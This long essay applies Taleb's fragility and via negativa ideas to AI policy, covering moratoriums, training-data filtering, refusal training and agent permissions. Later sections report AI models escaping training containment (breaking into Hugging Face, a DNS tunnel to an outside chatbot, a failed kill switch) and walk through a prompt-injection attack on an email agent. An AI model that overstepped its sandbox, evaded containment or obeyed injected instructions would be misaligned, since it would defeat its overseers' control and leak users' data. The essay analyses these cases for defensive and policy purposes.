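# Removing Hazards, Keeping Backups and Spreading Control as Responses to AI Risk

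## Fragility, ruin and the remedies Taleb proposes

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is an essayist and former options trader who teaches risk engineering at New York University. His books, among them *The Black Swan* (2007) and *Antifragile* (2012), are about rare, extreme events and how people can cope with them without predicting them. In arguments about artificial intelligence, people mostly borrow his case for refusing any gamble that could end in irreversible catastrophe, and use it to support a halt to AI development. Taleb also recommends removing harmful practices, keeping spare capacity, letting small things fail so that large ones don't, and pairing extreme caution in most matters with bold bets in a few. These remedies have fairly obvious counterparts in AI policy, but if AI can do catastrophic damage, putting it in more hands may give more people the chance to do that damage.

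### Harm that grows faster than the shock

Taleb defines a thing as fragile if the harm it suffers grows more than proportionally as shocks get bigger. If harm is the square of the shock, for example, one shock of size 10 causes 100 units of harm, while the same total shock split into ten shocks of size 1 causes only 10. If harm were proportional to the shock, the two cases would cause equal harm.

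Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, write this as Π(nz) < nΠ(z) for n greater than 1, where z is a level of stress and Π is the harm it does, counted as a negative number. (With the square law, Π(10) is −100 and 10 × Π(1) is −10.) The inequality holds up to the point where the thing breaks. They also argue that anything fragile that has lasted must respond to stress in this way. Close to 8,000 tiny earthquakes occur every day, about three million a year, and coffee cups survive them. If each tremor did its proportional share of the damage of a big one, the cups would have crumbled long ago. The argument is reasonable for cups but weaker for anything new, because a system that came into use last year has no such record. Even where there is a long record, we can infer from it that small shocks do almost no harm, but not how steeply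 the harm rises after that.

The general result behind the example is Jensen's inequality, which the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a function that curves upward, the average of the outcomes is at least as large as the outcome of the average input. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, use a simple version of this gap to compare even and uneven schedules of cancer drugs: [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x). Here x is the average dose and λ is how far the doses swing around it. If f is the square law for harm, the gap is λ² whatever x is, so doubling the spread quadruples the extra harm. A steady shock of 5 causes harm of 25, while shocks that alternate between 0 and 10 also average 5 but cause an average harm of 50. A system that could tolerate the average shock if it were steady may therefore still be badly harmed when shocks vary around that average.

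Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the worst things AI might do, but Taleb and Douady also claim that one can detect fragility without them, by increasing the stress a little and checking whether the damage accelerates. They compare this to using a faulty ruler, which is useless for measuring a child's height but can show whether the child is growing. A company that relies on an AI service could ask whether a two-day outage would cost more than twice as much as a one-day outage, without estimating how likely either is. The check covers only the range of stress that someone can try out or simulate, so it may miss a sudden jump in damage beyond that range.

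Something is antifragile when it gains from moderate shocks and variation. A financial option is a clear example. In Scott Alexander's review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, oil costs $10 and you pay $1 for the right to buy it at $10 next year. If the price rises to $12, you make $1. If it rises to $110, you make $99. If it collapses, you let the option lapse and lose only the $1. The option is therefore worth more when the price is more volatile. Taleb and West add restrictions that popular uses of the word tend to drop. The gain holds only over some range of variation and for one particular source of it. Losses must also be limited, because "to do well one must first survive".

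Alexander complains that "antifragile" covers too much. Taleb applies it to options, evolution, exercise, taxi drivers, the Mafia and ancient Phoenicia, and Alexander asks whether these share anything or whether each is antifragile for its own reasons. His complaint is fair, because the cases differ. One can draw the curve for options and drug doses. In evolution, the population gains from shocks that kill individual animals. For Phoenicia, it isn't clear what the curve would plot. Calling an AI policy antifragile therefore means little until someone specifies what gains, from which shocks, and where the gain stops.

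### Losses with no way back

Ruin is a loss that later gains cannot reverse. In probability theory it is an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. A gambler with nothing left to stake is in such a state, and so is an extinct species. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on this idea in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*.

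Part of the case is arithmetic. If each exposure carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in ten thousand, each exposure looks reasonable on its own, but the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and over 99 percent after 50,000.

The conclusion assumes that p stays constant. If each exposure is half as risky as the one before, the chance of ruin never exceeds two in ten thousand, however long the series runs. I think much of the disagreement about AI is about whether developers learn enough from each generation of models to bring p down quickly, or whether stronger models keep pushing it up.

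## Fragility, ruin and the remedies Taleb proposes

### Why averages mislead when a loss is final

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If a bet raises your wealth by 50 percent with probability 0.99 and wipes you out otherwise, its expected return is 48.5 percent a round. If you stake everything 500 times in a row, your expected fortune is astronomical, but the chance that you have any money left is under 1 percent. The average is high only because of the rare histories in which you never lost. A society has only one run, so it can't count on getting that average.

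Taleb and colleagues also make the stronger claim that harm lasting forever is infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs any finite benefit. The same reasoning could count against precaution, since a halt to AI could conceivably leave people without some defence they turn out to need, and there is no way to compare infinite harms on both sides. To limit this problem, they invoke precaution only where harm can spread through a whole system and the largest single event dominates the total harm. They treat ordinary natural variation as practically free of ruin, based on a three-billion-year record. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management because an accident stays local, but they apply precaution to genetically modified crops because crops spread and nobody can recall them. The repeated-bet argument works without infinities and is the better one to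 apply to AI.

One also has to specify who or what faces ruin. A bankruptcy may ruin a restaurant's owner but is an ordinary event for the restaurant trade.

### The remedies, and where a moratorium fits

Taleb calls subtraction *via negativa*, after a theological tradition that describes God by what God is not. It means removing what harms a system before adding something meant to help. As Alexander summarizes the idea, nobody is likely to find a medicine that does as much good as smoking does harm, so the first step is to stop smoking. Additions may also have side effects that nobody foresees.

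Spare capacity, or redundancy, means that something else can take over when the main thing fails, as a second kidney does. The 1/n rule in the 2014 paper is closely related. An investor following it splits money equally over n funds instead of calculating an optimal mix, so that no single mistaken forecast ruins the whole investment. Under the square law, a shock of 10 that hits one system does 100 units of harm, while the same shock split equally across ten systems does 10 in total. Taleb and colleagues add that the rule works best when the sources of risk are uncorrelated. Where they move together, one has to cut the total exposure, because ten backups that all fail at once give about as much protection as one.

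Taleb also wants units to fail while they are small. He contrasts a bank employee on a fixed salary with the employee's brother, who drives a cab. The banker's income is steady until it drops to zero, whereas the driver has bad weeks and can respond to each by working a different neighbourhood. Taleb similarly opposes bailouts because he thinks they postpone many small failures until they become one big one. He even welcomes some overconfidence in people who open restaurants, but *A blindspot of AI ethics* (Loi and van der Plas, 2020) quotes his condition that their failures must not hurt others.

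The barbell combines very safe choices with a small share of risky ones whose losses are capped, and avoids medium-risk ones. Taleb's personal version in *Antifragile* rules out smoking, motorcycles and "mixing with the Eastern European mafias", after which he feels free to take any risk that can't kill him. His essay *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012) proposes a similar policy for research, which is to spread the budget over as many cheap trials as possible, keep what works and drop the rest. One trial in a thousand may bring half of all the gains, and nobody knows beforehand which one. The policy works only where each error does little harm, which isn't true of errors that make planes crash.

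Taleb and colleagues reserve moratoriums, the form of subtraction that removes an activity altogether, for possible systemic ruin. Even then, they see building barriers that stop a failure from spreading as another option, since people could go on experimenting locally. Where no barrier is possible, they want rigorous vetting for global harm before anyone acts, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. They also warn against invoking precaution for local harms, comparing this to dangerous surgery on a benign growth. So anyone who cites this work in favour of an AI moratorium has to show that the harm could be systemic and that nothing short of stopping would keep it local.

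### Taleb on AI, and other people's uses of Taleb

People other than Taleb have made most of the applications of these remedies to AI. Some of his recent remarks on AI concern share prices. After the chip maker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value in January 2025, he warned that later falls could be two or three times as large, Fortune (2025) reported. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026), he told Bloomberg Television in October 2026 that naive investors were buying anything connected with AI, even though the pioneers of a technology rarely make the money.

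When the podcaster Joseph Walker pressed him on catastrophe, Taleb declined to apply precaution to AI. He said that one can shut down a computer, and added, "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know." Walker then raised the harder case of AI that improves itself by automating AI research. Taleb said he would first see whether AI could do that, and impose constraints if it could. He also holds that precaution applies to deploying a technology and not to researching it.

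This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, in which he and his co-authors insist that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful. He could reply that precaution requires some way for harm to spread, and that he sees none in a machine with an off switch. But that is a claim about computers rather than probability, so someone could reject it, keep his framework and reach the opposite conclusion. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy reaches that conclusion without relying on Taleb. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, arguing that no complex software will run forever without a single mistake. He is making the repeated-exposure argument and assuming that p never falls far enough.

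Loi and van der Plas raise a different concern, arguing that society loses the accidents it learns from if most organizations follow predictions drawn from past data. In one of their imagined cases, Alexander Fleming obeys a research-recommendation system, has a student tidy the bench, and never discovers penicillin. They offer only invented cases, so the size of the effect is unknown.

"Antifragile" also has a technical sense in AI safety. In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) define it using the gap in real-world value between the best possible policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and the policy that looks best under the developers' partly mistaken picture of the world. New attacks and accidents give developers a chance to correct that picture. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if the average gap shrinks over successive corrections,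 and fragile if it grows. They want developers to keep stress-testing systems after release, in simulations or on a small scale where failures are recoverable, instead of trusting one test before launch.

Jin and Lee's argument doesn't fully support their claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable. The theorem they rely on shows that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs under which a disastrous policy looks optimal. It doesn't show that developers hold such beliefs. History provides better support for the claim, since researchers keep finding kinds of attack that the field had thought impractical. Jin and Lee describe finding reliable methods for shrinking the gap as an open problem.

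They also rightly contrast their definition with Taleb's. Theirs concerns an AI system that improves through stress, and it doesn't cover how much a hospital or bank loses when the system fails anyway. Users of a model that gets better every month may well drop their fallback. Under the square law, ten failures of size 1 do 10 units of harm and a single failure of size 5 does 25, so a more reliable model could leave its users worse off, and making society less exposed to AI requires separate work.

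### Three meanings of "decentralization"

People who want to decentralize AI may mean any of three things. Decentralization of supply means that an AI service has many independent sources, so that a hospital, for example, can switch when its provider goes down. Decentralization of control means that many parties decide how to build and use AI, and none of them dominates. Proliferation means that more people or organizations gain a dangerous capability, such as help with making a pathogen.

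Supply, control and dangerous capability can easily spread to different degrees. A government could license a hundred providers and dictate the same rules to all of them, so there would be many suppliers but one controller. Or twenty states could jointly run the only laboratory allowed to train the strongest models. They would share control, but supply would depend on one laboratory, and dangerous capability might hardly spread at all.

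Open-weight models are another case where the three are connected. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Releasing them lets other companies host the model, ends the developer's control over its use, and passes on any dangerous abilities it has. The size of these effects depends on the system. A narrow system does one bounded task, such as predicting the structure of a protein, while a general agent pursues goals over many steps and across many kinds of task. A narrow system's one task may still be dangerous, but it is easier to predict what people could do with the system before it is released.

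The 1/n rule favours splitting things up when each part can fail without bringing down the rest. An AI provider's outage can meet that condition if its customers have an alternative. An engineered pandemic does not meet it, so each additional actor able to cause one adds to the risk of ruin.

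## The case for removing hazards before adding safeguards

Taleb's preference for subtraction rests mainly on a view about what people can know:

1. People know more about what harms than about what helps.
2. A new remedy brings side effects that nobody foresees.
3. Taking something away brings fewer such surprises.
4. So people should remove known hazards first, and add safeguards for whatever danger is left.

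Most of the support for these steps comes from medicine, where *iatrogenics* means harm that treatment causes. The painkiller Vioxx is a good test case, partly because it doesn't fit all the steps.

### What Vioxx supports

The argument starts from a point of logic. Farnam Street's *A Wonderfully Simple Heuristic to Recognize Charlatans* quotes Taleb as saying that one observation can disprove a statement that millions of observations could hardly confirm. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

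A single case rarely proves that a drug is harmful. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers, so no single heart attack could refute the claim that Vioxx was safe. Its maker, Merck, knew by the launch in 1999 that the drug relieved pain, but the harm took five more years to establish. In a trial of 8,076 arthritis patients, 0.5 percent of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. A later trial with a placebo group established the harm, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

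People could have known about the danger of Vioxx sooner. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British family doctors' records to compare patients' use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. The danger showed up within two years of the launch. In other cases, people had evidence of harm but didn't publish it. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Drugs of that class probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. So the first step holds for harms that someone has already demonstrated, but when a product is new, its benefits are often easier to see than its harms.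 An AI developer can likewise measure a model's abilities before release, while some of the harm may take years to appear.

Vioxx is better evidence for the second step. A patient with mild joint pain could gain little more than some relief, while the possible harm had no such limit. More than 80 million people took the drug, and the later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply these figures to get a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. That is probably too high, because they found a clear increase in risk only after three months of continuous use. Just over half of the current users in their comparison group had taken the drug for three months or less. A separate estimate is about 100,000 heart attacks in the United States.

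Only about 4 percent of new drugs later leave the market because of serious harms that trials missed. The case against adding things therefore depends on the few additions that do enormous damage, and it works only where the expected benefit is small. Taleb accepts this limit and favours aggressive experimental treatment for people who are otherwise likely to die.

The third step is plausible when removing a hazard returns people to conditions they have lived in before. Patients had managed with naproxen for years before Vioxx, so doctors knew roughly what going back would involve.

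### Removing a capability or filtering it

Regulators and Merck first added a safeguard, then removed the hazard. In 2002 they added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to the drug's label, but pharmacies kept selling it. According to *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals*, about 2 million Americans were still taking the drug when it was withdrawn in 2004.

AI developers face a similar choice. A developer worried about engineered pathogens could leave the relevant papers out of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Or the developer could train on everything and add a filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The model would still have the capability, and anyone who found a phrasing that the filter misses could use it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Adding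 more filters helps less if they all miss the same phrasings.

Removal can fail too, since a user might supply the missing papers or the model might work out the answer from general biology. It is also blunter than a filter, because a model that never learned the material can't help anyone with it, including a vaccine researcher whom a filter could let through.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes the model itself, but much of the dangerous knowledge may remain, so refusal training is more like filtering than removal.

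### Whether prohibitions are finite

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) applies Taleb's idea to how developers train models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. Cheng argues that "better" depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want, and that these factors interact, so no finite set of examples can capture them. People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to flatter.

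Cheng considers prohibitions discrete, finite and independently checkable. His examples include bans on generating malware, giving instructions for violence and revealing private information. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of allowed answers and never permits one that an earlier prohibition ruled out. He claims that after enough prohibitions, nearly any remaining answer is acceptable.

Cheng's examples don't support this very well. Code that encrypts every file on a disk may be ransomware or part of a backup tool. A medical record is private when a stranger asks for it but not when the patient does. The rule "Do not reveal private information" is short, but applying it requires the same knowledge of context that Cheng says makes preferences intractable.

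Shrinking the set of allowed answers also doesn't guarantee good ones. A model that refuses every request breaks none of the three prohibitions. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training, and would reserve prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. This position is easier to defend, though much of the trouble with context arises in safety.

### Training only on wrong answers

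Cheng ran no experiments. His main evidence is *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), who trained two of Alibaba's small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong. Standard methods such as PPO and GRPO reward the right solutions and penalize the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues also tested the rewards alone and the penalties alone.

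The table shows the percentage of test problems from the same collection that the larger model got right in at least one attempt.

| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

A model trained only with penalties scored within a point of PPO on a single attempt. Training only with rewards made the model repeat the solutions it already tended to produce, and over 256 attempts it did worse than with no training.

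A model can improve even if no answer is ever marked as right. Suppose it is about to finish a sum and gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.4 and 8 a probability of 0.1. It writes 6, which is wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' simplified analysis, the penalty lowers the score for 6 in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. It raises the score for 7 in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and for 8 in proportion to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Most of the increase goes to 7, the model's second choice, which helps if the answer is 7 but mainly moves the model towards another mistake if the answer is 8.

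The same formula barely penalizes an answer the model is very confident in. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.99, the push against it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is a twenty-fifth of the push at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps penalties from wiping out basic knowledge such as grammar, but it would also protect a dangerous answer the model is confident in. The method suppresses some outputs and keeps most of what the model knows, so its success isn't evidence about removing capabilities.

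The result also depends heavily on the model. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and performance fell after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models. With negative-only training, one model, given 32 attempts per problem, did as well as it did with the standard method. Another model's reasoning deteriorated, and the third made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that negative-only training helps mainly where a model is already good at the task, which fits the arithmetic above.

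Wu and colleagues also tested unreliable marking. On logic puzzles that one Qwen model could barely do, correct marking raised its score from 1.5 to 42.6 percent. Random marking raised it only to 10.2 percent, and rewarding wrong answers lowered it to zero. A program can easily and reliably check a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with a known one, but nobody has an equivalent way to check whether an answer helps someone commit violence.

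Even a perfect result in mathematics would do little to support Cheng's main claim. The same program marks answers right and wrong, so the experiment can't show that prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences. Choosing which wrong answers to train on also takes judgement. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. In safety, near misses are the borderline requests that people find hardest to classify. Prohibitions may also work less well as instructions. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", because the latter requires them to suppress a habit.

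### Safeguards that postpone a worse failure

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), gives a different argument for caution about added safeguards. In its example, a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb to a height where the fall kills her, so she shouldn't be given it.

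Applied to AI, the argument depends on four assumptions: a serious failure will happen; the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be; safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that first failure; and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

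Whether safeguards are worth adding depends heavily on how likely the AI is to fail despite them. Suppose harm is the square of the system's power. Without safeguards, the AI fails at power 4 and does 16 units of harm. With them, it would fail at power 10 and do 100 units. If failure is certain, the safeguards make the harm much worse. But if they cut the chance of ever failing to 10 percent, the expected harm is 10 units, and they are worth having, at least if the harm would not be ruinous.

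Cappelen and colleagues call this hope "optimism" and doubt that safety can stay ahead of danger for long. Safety measures depend on fallible people, reliability gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and even a brief lapse may be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a catastrophic one certain, particularly if people stop building stronger systems at some point.

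Another reply is to limit the damage when an AI system fails, for instance by restricting what it can reach. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same human weaknesses limit such measures, and that reducing the damage may encourage people to build stronger AI. They do allow for measures that both prevent failures and reduce their harm, like handles fixed along a climber's route.

The strongest reply seems to be that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to minimize. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but it also saves lives. They respond that later AI disasters aren't certain in the way the later attacks are, and that an early failure might prompt people to prevent a later one. But anyone who withholds safeguards for that reason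 is relying on people to learn from the failure, and they may not. Many people would also have died by then, since Cappelen and colleagues set the threshold for a failure at 10,000 deaths.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, objects that the main safety measure many people propose is to pause or halt. Pausing or halting is like telling the climber to come down, and the chalk argument doesn't count against it. The argument also doesn't obviously count against leaving out a dangerous capability, which can make a failure less harmful at any given level of power. It is most troubling for safeguards that mainly make developers comfortable releasing a more powerful system.

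### Objections to subtraction

When something people already use is removed, they may turn to a substitute, so the value of removing it depends on how dangerous the substitute is. *Actions following adverse drug events* reports that after Vioxx left the Australian market, use of a similar drug, meloxicam, rose over the following year. Another related drug, lumiracoxib, gained subsidized status in 2006, spread quickly, and left the market just over a year later. When Britain phased out the painkiller co-proxamol, prescriptions for it fell 53 percent below the earlier trend between 2005 and 2010, but *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* records rises of 23 percent for co-codamol and 19 percent for tramadol.

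Taleb's answer is to trust what has lasted. A practice that has survived for centuries may be useful in ways nobody notices, so one should hesitate before removing it, whereas a recent invention has no such record. This favours removing AI practices early, before hospitals and companies organize their work around them. It favours leaving a capability out of training even more, since nobody depends on it yet. The argument weakens with each year that people use a system, and once they rely on it, a gradual withdrawal with a tested replacement is safer than an abrupt one.

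The other main objection is that losing a benefit is a harm. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that in the trial of 8,076 patients, Vioxx caused about half as many serious stomach and gut injuries as naproxen. If a patient bleeds internally because Vioxx is no longer available, its removal has harmed them. Likewise, someone may die of a disease that a more capable AI would have helped to cure.

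Society can usually recover a delayed benefit later, but it can't recover from ruin. Some people may die waiting for the benefit, though, so the delay still has to count against removing a hazard. The case for removal is stronger when people can get most of the benefit some other way. Most users of a general chatbot would lose very little if it had never learned how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and the few virologists who need that knowledge could use a separate model under tight access controls.

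## AI practices that could be removed, and what removal has achieved

Developers and governments have cut back several hazardous practices in AI and the software industry around it, including training on hazardous biology, live internet access during training, permissions that an agent doesn't need, AI authority over nuclear launch, and updates that reach every customer at once. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the first, but most of the evidence on the others comes from accidents and demonstrations.

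### Hazardous material in training data

Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it (train it further on material of their choice). A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, are usually enough to undo methods that suppress knowledge after training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether keeping knowledge out of a model's training makes it harder to add later. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on everything. For the others, they searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Roughly 92 percent of the documents passed this search.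 The strictest filter removed the rest. A gentler filter, used only in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier that let the harmless ones back in. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing at random. The filtered models did about as well as chance on a harder version in which they couldn't compare the options. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

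The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text also made no difference, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

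A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues bears directly on Taleb's preference for subtraction over addition. Besides filtering, they added documents of deliberately false biology, expecting these to protect the model further. The additions worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the model's score. The researchers suspect the false documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well.

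Filtering gave no protection when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, so an agent with a search tool could recover much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could simply read it. This argument is fair for a single fact, but weaker for a long project in which the model combines many passages and explains how to apply them. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

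The main drawback is lost knowledge. The strict filter removed over 8 percent of the documents, many of them probably harmless, and standard tests may miss some of the effects. A company that hosts its own model can restore some of this knowledge by giving trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing papers. This approach isn't safe with an open-weight model.

It's uncertain how far these results apply to current models, because the test models were weak even for their size. The method seems to work better for removing facts than attitudes, since other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into producing it. The practice also returns whenever another developer trains a comparable model without the filter. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run 10,000, but may struggle to find good training material.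 The collection used here and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

### Live internet access during training

A model with internet access during training can act on other people's computers before its developer knows how it behaves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, models being tested for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

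OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from moving research into more isolated environments. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

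These measures didn't prevent a smaller escape on September 20. An agent training on a search task found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that matches web names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But stopping the job took about two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

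OpenAI now trains its frontier (most capable) models offline. They search a stored copy of the web instead of the live one, as Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the new arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reasons that developers can't yet rely on a model's own good behaviour to prevent harm during research, so they must rely mainly on containment and monitoring. A central control can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it.

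In this case, removing internet access requires adding many technical controls. A training cluster consists of thousands of computers that have to exchange data, and staff need to get software in and results out. To keep the models offline, OpenAI restricts what each program may do, runs it inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and blocks traffic at the edge of the network. It also uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Taleb's argument that subtraction brings fewer surprises than addition therefore applies only partly here, because the barriers that keep the models offline can have flaws of their own.

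OpenAI's figures mostly measure how quickly it can detect and stop an escape, and don't show how much rarer escapes have become. The drawbacks include delay and probably some loss of skill, because a model can't learn from a stored page how to deal with a site that changes or responds.

Models regain internet access as soon as training ends and use begins. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff try the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk, and from then on relies more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Outside testers may also want internet access to make their tests realistic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, turned on live internet access for a hacking exercise in July 2026 so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It later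 identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI reported that two involved an OpenAI model and the others involved another laboratory's.

### Permissions an agent does not need

An AI agent can leak its owner's data without intending to, because it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. The software developer Simon Willison named this attack "prompt injection". It works because a language model receives the owner's request and the attacker's text as one stream, and can't reliably tell whose instructions to obey.

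Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Each is useful on its own, and many popular tools provide more than one. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out.

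Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because an agent that deletes files or makes payments can do damage without sending data out.

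Meta's example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which summarizes new mail and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker's address. The bot reads the email to summarize it, treats the instructions as the user's, searches the inbox and forwards the messages.

Now suppose the bot can send email only to addresses the user has already approved. It still reads the spam and may still be fooled into gathering the private messages and drafting the email, but it can't send it because the attacker's address isn't on the list. This prevents the leak even though no person or machine has recognized the attack.

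Removing either of the other elements would also stop the attack. If the bot read mail only from trusted senders, it would never see the spam, but the user would get no summaries of other mail. If it had no access to the inbox, there would be nothing to steal, but the bot would be of little use. Restricting where it can send mail takes the least away from the user, but it works only if every route by which data can leave is found. For example, an agent can pass data to an attacker just by loading an image from a web address that contains the data.

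A filter that looks for malicious instructions is weaker because the attacker can keep trying. Willison scorns products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 different emails would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sent 100 would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined attacker learns from failures, so the real chances of success are probably higher.

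Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two has gaps. It doesn't stop an agent from making mistakes or sending spam, and human approval does little good if people click "yes" without reading. Under the rule, an agent can switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. For example, it could research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's private files. It might still carry malicious instructions from the web, but it could no longer send the files to anyone.

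Users tend to gradually restore unneeded permissions for convenience. Someone who connects an email tool on Monday and a web browser on Tuesday may assemble all three elements without noticing, and no single vendor can prevent it. Constant requests for approval are also tiresome. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several paid plans. In this mode, the agent carries out many actions without asking first.

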